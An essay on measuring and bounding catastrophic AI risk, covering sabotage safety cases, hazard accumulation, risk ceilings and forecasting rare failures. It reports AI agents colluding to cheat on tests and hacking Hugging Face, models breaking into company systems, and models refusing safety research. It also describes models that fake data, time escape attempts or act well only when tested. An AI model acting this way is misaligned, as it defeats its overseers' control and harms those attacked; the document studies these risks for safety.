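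Accidental faults show how long diffuse failures can take to diagnose. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained about its quality for six weeks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated changes that affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so users reported very different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had resolved all three by 20 April. The year before, three infrastructure bugs at first looked like normal variation in performance, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes.

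Nobody was trying to hide these faults, and paying customers were complaining about them. Sabotage that did as much damage would probably take longer to find. The engineers found the causes in both cases, but faults that nobody traced would not have produced a report.

### Whether small harms add up

Many small errors do not necessarily add up to a large harm. If 10,000 errors each push a project one step in the same direction, they move it 10,000 steps. If each pushes it one step forwards or backwards at random, they typically move it only about 100 steps, the square root of 10,000.

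*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from one try to the next. Across all the tasks and leading models measured, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model spent reasoning and acting.

This result is encouraging for anyone worried that errors will steadily serve some hidden goal. But random errors cancel only when one can undo another, and a second bug in a program rarely repairs the first. The result also describes the models' ordinary failures, whereas a model that chose its errors to serve a goal could make them look random on any one task. UK AISI wants researchers to work out how developers can ensure that, if training limits how often a model errs, the remaining errors have no harmful pattern.

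Harmful acts may also have to be weak to stay hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

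The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so one that raised it more often might have had more effect but would have been easier to notice. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election if a chatbot with many millions of users produced it, and the harm would then build up across people more than over time.

### A safety case that tolerates some errors

Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and its developers reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that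 the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge decides between them, and training rewards the winner. If the rules are good enough, honesty should be the best strategy. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
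2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause such an outcome. Buhl and colleagues argue that successful research sabotage would take many bad actions, because the finished paper would have to be wrong in a way that survived further checking. If the agent is unlikely to make Z errors in one run, a limit on its error rate may be enough, even if it still makes some errors.

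Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, its error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 20 errors. The agent makes ten errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, it makes 20 or more in only about 0.3% of runs.

But an average error rate does not guarantee that errors are independent. An agent that makes 20 errors in half of its runs and none in the others also has an error rate of 1%, but it sabotages half of its runs. The error rate alone guarantees only that the chance of Z or more errors in a run of n actions is at most nε/Z. To bring that bound down to 0.3%, the developers would need an error rate of about 0.007%, around 150 times lower. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent uses each error as harmfully as it can, and such an agent could do more harm by grouping its errors.

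The argument also depends on each run being isolated. If sabotage takes 200 errors, independent errors will almost never reach that number in one run. But if the agent can continue its sabotage from one run to the next, it will reach 200 after about 20 runs, or ten days at two runs a day. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Agents in separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they are copies of the same system and may reason alike.

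A later incident made isolation look harder to achieve. In one week of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (restricted computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, according to Greenblatt (2026). This shows that developers cannot assume agents are isolated just because they run in separate sandboxes. It does not show that isolation would fail in the safety case's data centre, which would have no outside connection.

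### How many errors sabotage takes

Z depends on what the sabotage is meant to achieve. Slowing down a research programme might take hundreds of spoiled experiments, but a single false result might be enough to persuade a company that its next model is safe, if the company relies heavily enough on that result.

Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2025 sketch, argue that a safety verdict can be disastrously wrong even if every piece of evidence behind it is correct, because people can make mistakes when they combine the evidence.

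Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers each report a test of the model, and none finds a problem. Each test always passes a safe model and passes a dangerous one half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption, and so succeed or fail together, the ten tests provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still 33%. In that case, a company that treats the tests as independent will be far too confident that the model is safe, even though no agent has faked anything.

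A wrong verdict of this kind can turn a diffuse failure into a concentrated one. The misleading evidence builds up over many experiments, but the company acts on it in a single decision to release the model.

Z can also fall over time. Buhl and colleagues note that the training which keeps an agent honest may also make it more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions. Such an agent might also mislead people using only true statements, which would not show up in a count of errors.

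Direct tests have found little sabotage so far. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of research sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research, but an open refusal is easy to notice. Much more capable models have since replaced the four tested. The result is good evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage by those four models, and weaker evidence against sabotage that looks like ordinary error.

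Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. Among other things, there is no way yet to show that an agent is not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. They also expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a few errors could cause a disaster before retraining could correct them.

### Harm that fits neither definition

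The attack on Hugging Face began among the agents on the message board, and 700 of them joined it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes it as a coordinated hack that lasted several days. The attack took many actions but little time, and people could still correct much of the harm, so it was neither clearly diffuse nor clearly concentrated. Many agents working at once can do in days what would take one agent months, which leaves people less time to use the many chances to notice what the agents are doing.

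Some acts are harmful only in combination. Suppose an AI writes two parts of a program, one that passes on whatever a user types and another that runs what it receives. Each is written on the assumption that the other checks the input for malicious commands. Either would be safe if that were true, but neither part checks, so together they let an intruder take control. Someone who looks at one part at a time may see nothing wrong, and a program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to consider.

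Christiano's definition covers this case. It measures the loss from each decision assuming that an aligned system makes all the later ones. An aligned system would have written a second part that was safe to use with the first, so nearly all the loss comes from the AI's second decision. If the intruder could do great damage, ρ is large and the setting is not low-stakes, even though neither part looks dangerous. A developer who judges each act separately will therefore underestimate ρ.

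The acts can also come from different systems, none of which is trying to cause harm. If a thousand trading agents each sell a small holding when prices fall by 5%, each sale may be sensible, but together they can cause a crash. The harm is slight until enough agents sell, and then it is sudden. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "alignment does not compose", because aligned systems can still cause harm when they interact with one another and with human institutions. The experimental evidence is less clear than the trading example because, as the paper acknowledges, none of the studies it discusses showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Faults in individual agents may therefore explain some of the results.

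## Cumulative risk over long AI deployments

A company may run AI systems for years, replacing each one after a few months with a more capable one. Two kinds of risk add up over that time. State hazard accrues for as long as a system of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows, regardless of how fast the company makes the advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

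Suppose a company plans to introduce three models in turn. Their state hazards are 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% a month, and introducing each one adds a step hazard of 2%. The table gives the totals up to the day the company retires the third model.

| Months with each model | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.084 | 0.06 | 13% |
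| 12 | 0.168 | 0.06 | 20% |

Going four times as slowly quadruples the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so the chance of a catastrophe doubles.

The comparison changes if the company never retires the third model. The fast programme reaches the most dangerous model after six months and then keeps running it. By the end of the third year its total risk is 31%, compared with 20% for the slow programme. In this example, slowing down raises the total risk only if the danger ends, or at least falls, after the last stage.

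Bostrom was wary of developing advanced AI quickly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. On that view, waiting adds relatively little risk and is worthwhile if people use the time to make the step safer.

### When faster progress lowers the total

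Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress often makes long-term survival more likely. They write δ(A) for the hazard at technology level A and add it up over levels instead of months:

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Doubling the speed of progress at any level halves the hazard that accrues there, because speed is the divisor. If the total hazard H is finite, a temporary burst of speed lowers it. If H is infinite, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst makes no difference. Stopping progress keeps the hazard at a fixed positive level forever, which also makes a catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924, when the hazard may have been lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

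However, the paper acknowledges that a society that stops at a very low hazard can expect to last longer than one that hurries to a higher hazard and stays there.

Faster progress helps only if society is already on course to become much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this could happen because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the hazard first rises with technology, then falls as governments spend more on reducing it. The chance of surviving forever is positive only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer. With one illustrative set of figures, that chance is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points. A one-time risk of just over 1% from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

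The argument also holds only if safety measures speed up along with everything else. In the paper's counterexample, dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)² regardless of k. The cumulative hazard H is then 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.8 increases H from 2 to 5 and cuts the chance of survival from 14% to 0.7%. If k is 1 or more, survival is impossible. If AI capabilities accelerated and safety research did not, the result would resemble this counterexample more than the case where both speed up together.

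The effect of speed on step hazard depends on how the danger of an advance grows with its pace. Suppose the hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the monthly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of months, so it multiplies the total by 2^(ζ − 1). The total doesn't change if ζ is 1, doubles if ζ is 2 and falls by 29% if ζ is one half. Speed can lower the total even when ζ is somewhat above 1 if governments respond well, because faster progress gives them a reason to take more precautions.

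In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that, given that some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The result concerns technology as a whole, so it only weakly supports speeding up AI in particular.

### A ceiling of 1% a month

A regulator could limit the risk from AI development directly instead of limiting its speed. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, describes four ways the American government could slow the most advanced AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause. The most ambitious is a cap on risk, under which "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors with the same access as an employee of each company would judge the risk.

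The 1% comes from a worked example by the group, which forecasts AI development. The example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a cap could reduce the chance to about 40%. Dividing that risk among three companies gives an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

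The next table shows how much risk the ceiling permits if every company stays exactly at it.

| Time | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 3% |
| One year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| Five years | 45% | 84% |

The 42% for three companies over 18 months is close to the group's 40% target, but the cap is supposed to slow companies down. If the period lasted 30 months instead, the average risk would have to be about 0.6% per company per month for the total to be 40%.

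The AI Futures Project calls the threshold of a 1% hazard per month enormously high in one sense. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, or 14,000 times as much, for a far worse outcome. To keep the total risk from three companies below 1% over five years, each would have to stay below about one in 18,000 a month. The group nevertheless thinks that even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

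To check compliance, the assessors would have to estimate the monthly hazard from evidence other than a count of catastrophes. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 months without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 1%. The proposal warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates. It also suggests a maximum above 1% late in the period, since 1% is only an average and the early months may carry less risk.

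### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

A ceiling on hazard may force a company to wait until its models are safer while rivals abroad carry on. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling and a deadline, so that no level of capability arrives more than a year late.

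In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute (chips and the data centres that run them) among serving customers, research into more capable models and safety research. Capability research goes faster as models improve, because the models help with it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

monthly hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is how fast capability grows. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

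Gan's scenario covers the same 18 months as the AI Futures Project's example. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Three-quarters of the danger then falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable and are improving fastest. The scenario sets a ceiling of 4.9% a month on the combined hazard, or 1.6% for each of three companies, and at full speed the companies exceed it after 13 months.

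Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the ceiling, and reaching the ceiling would require halving it nearly six times. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so using all of it for safety instead of 5% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, and each halving still takes about three months. The laboratory therefore needs at least 17 months of learning, and it has 30 (the original 18 plus the year's delay). But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any policy.

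Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For a year, the laboratory stops improving its models and uses all its compute for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have taken half the compute now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. The policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, a minimum called the policy's productivity bound. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether some other policy would work.

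| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | none |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| Same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of compute into safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% loss is harsher than it sounds, because customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. Those months are a small part of the five-year total because service value grows so fast afterwards.

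A monthly ceiling on hazard only loosely limits the total risk. If the hazard stayed at the scenario's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower chance because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly.

### What the 75% and the 8% rest on

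These percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The group offered its figures as an example and described itself as highly uncertain. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose a value to fit the group's figures by calculating how productive the research would have to be for a year's pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. At that value, a month of research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of every later hazard.

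Other forecasters put the starting risk much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the starting risk, the minimum productivity stays at 57% or 69%. Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends more on the productivity of safety research than on the starting risk.

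If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down raise the chance of catastrophe, as the distinction between state and step hazard implies. One option from the AI Futures Project is to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. When safety research is useless, Gan's version of that option raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. Letting only older models help with research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when state hazard is highest.

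The two sources also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the period, when more capable models can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best because it protects every later model and the models in use during the pause are still fairly safe. A late pause is better only if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve and much of the early knowledge stops being useful. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a year's pause is after nine months. Even then, waiting lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

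For long deployments, the most important assumption may be that the danger ends when the 18-month programme, however delayed, is complete. Gan counts hazard only up to that point, as the AI Futures Project does for its 75% figure. The reasoning is that very capable AI that is still under control could help make its successors safe. In the 8% case, however, the final model still has a state hazard of about 2.5% a month when development ends. If the laboratory kept using it and learned nothing more about safety, the chance of catastrophe over the next year would be 26%. If safety research continued at its usual 5% of compute, the remaining risk over all time would be about 34%. A policy that gets through the most dangerous period of development can therefore leave most of the total risk for later.

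### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

To enforce a limit on risk, assessors would need to estimate how often a model does something dangerous. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions a day, so a failure that never appears in testing could still happen many times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A model's answers vary, so a query that produces a safe answer today may have a small chance of producing a dangerous one tomorrow. The method measures that chance for each test query and studies how the largest values grow with the number of queries:

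1. Estimate p, the chance that a query produces the behaviour, either from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or by collecting many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

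The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the relationship in the third step is close to a straight line.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). Ten times as many queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 has a 0.2% chance, the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance and the worst in a million a 6.5% chance. The forecast can reach these levels even though the test may not have produced any dangerous answers.

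Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with tens or hundreds of thousands of queries. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or avoid shutdown.

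The log-normal forecasts, included for comparison, come from fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Extreme-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: chance for the worst query | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
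| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a set level of risk | 0.76–0.84 (6–7 times) | 3.31–4.04 (2,000–11,000 times) |
| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (20 times) | 2.5 (300 times) |
| Misaligned choices: share of background instructions that cause one | 1.05 (11 times) | 4.10 (13,000 times) |

The bell curve does badly because ordinary queries determine its shape, while most of the risk comes from a few extreme ones. It also tends to underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the first row, it did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-tail method.

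An error of a factor of 20 is still large for a regulator with a fixed ceiling, because a forecast of one in 10,000 could mean a true chance of one in 500. The method did better in a smaller, more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled full answers and looked for useful instructions. Its forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. No forecast covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

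### A system that picks its moment

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they warn that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

The assumption is even less safe if the model waits for a good opportunity. Suppose a model behaves well unless it sees that an attempt to escape its developer's control would probably succeed, and that one query in ten million gives it such a chance. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.01% chance of including such a query. The ten highest scores will come from accidental slips, so the line can predict more slips but not an escape attempt. At a billion queries a day, the model would have about 100 such chances each day. A record without incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, as it is with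 a human attacker who waits for a good opportunity.

Testers can search for dangerous circumstances instead of sampling ordinary ones, for example by adjusting prompts until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, or find one so rare that it would never occur in use. A model that recognises it is being tested may also behave well throughout the search.

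Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how much the choice of cases can affect a failure rate. The company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 records, in which the models had entered real companies' systems. It later found a fourth in records the first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other incidents as serious.

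Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. Most of the extra records probably gave the models no comparable opportunity. All four incidents came from tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet, so the lower rate would be a poor guide to how often incidents occur when a model has both a hacking task and a real network to attack.

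### Risk that is low because models are limited

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

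METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing them.

If the hazard is low because capability is limited, it should rise as capability does. The next table compares two hazards that both start at an assumed 0.01% a month today, one that stays constant and one that doubles every six months.

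| Time | Hazard stays at 0.01% a month | Hazard doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Five years | 0.6% | 58% |

After a year, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart because a catastrophe is very unlikely in either. In the second, where the hazard keeps doubling, three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the fifth year. The doubling time is invented, and better safeguards could slow or reverse the rise. But a company that projects its first year's hazard over five years assumes that safeguards will improve at least as fast as capabilities make failures more dangerous.

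AI capabilities are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Assessors may therefore find it harder to tell when a model no longer has a limitation that kept it safe.

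In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's report lists as one of its limitations that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

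A new model therefore needs its own estimate of state hazard and an estimate of the step hazard of introducing it. A developer may replace the model after only a few months, which leaves a very short record, and the records of earlier models add little evidence if those models could not have caused a catastrophe.
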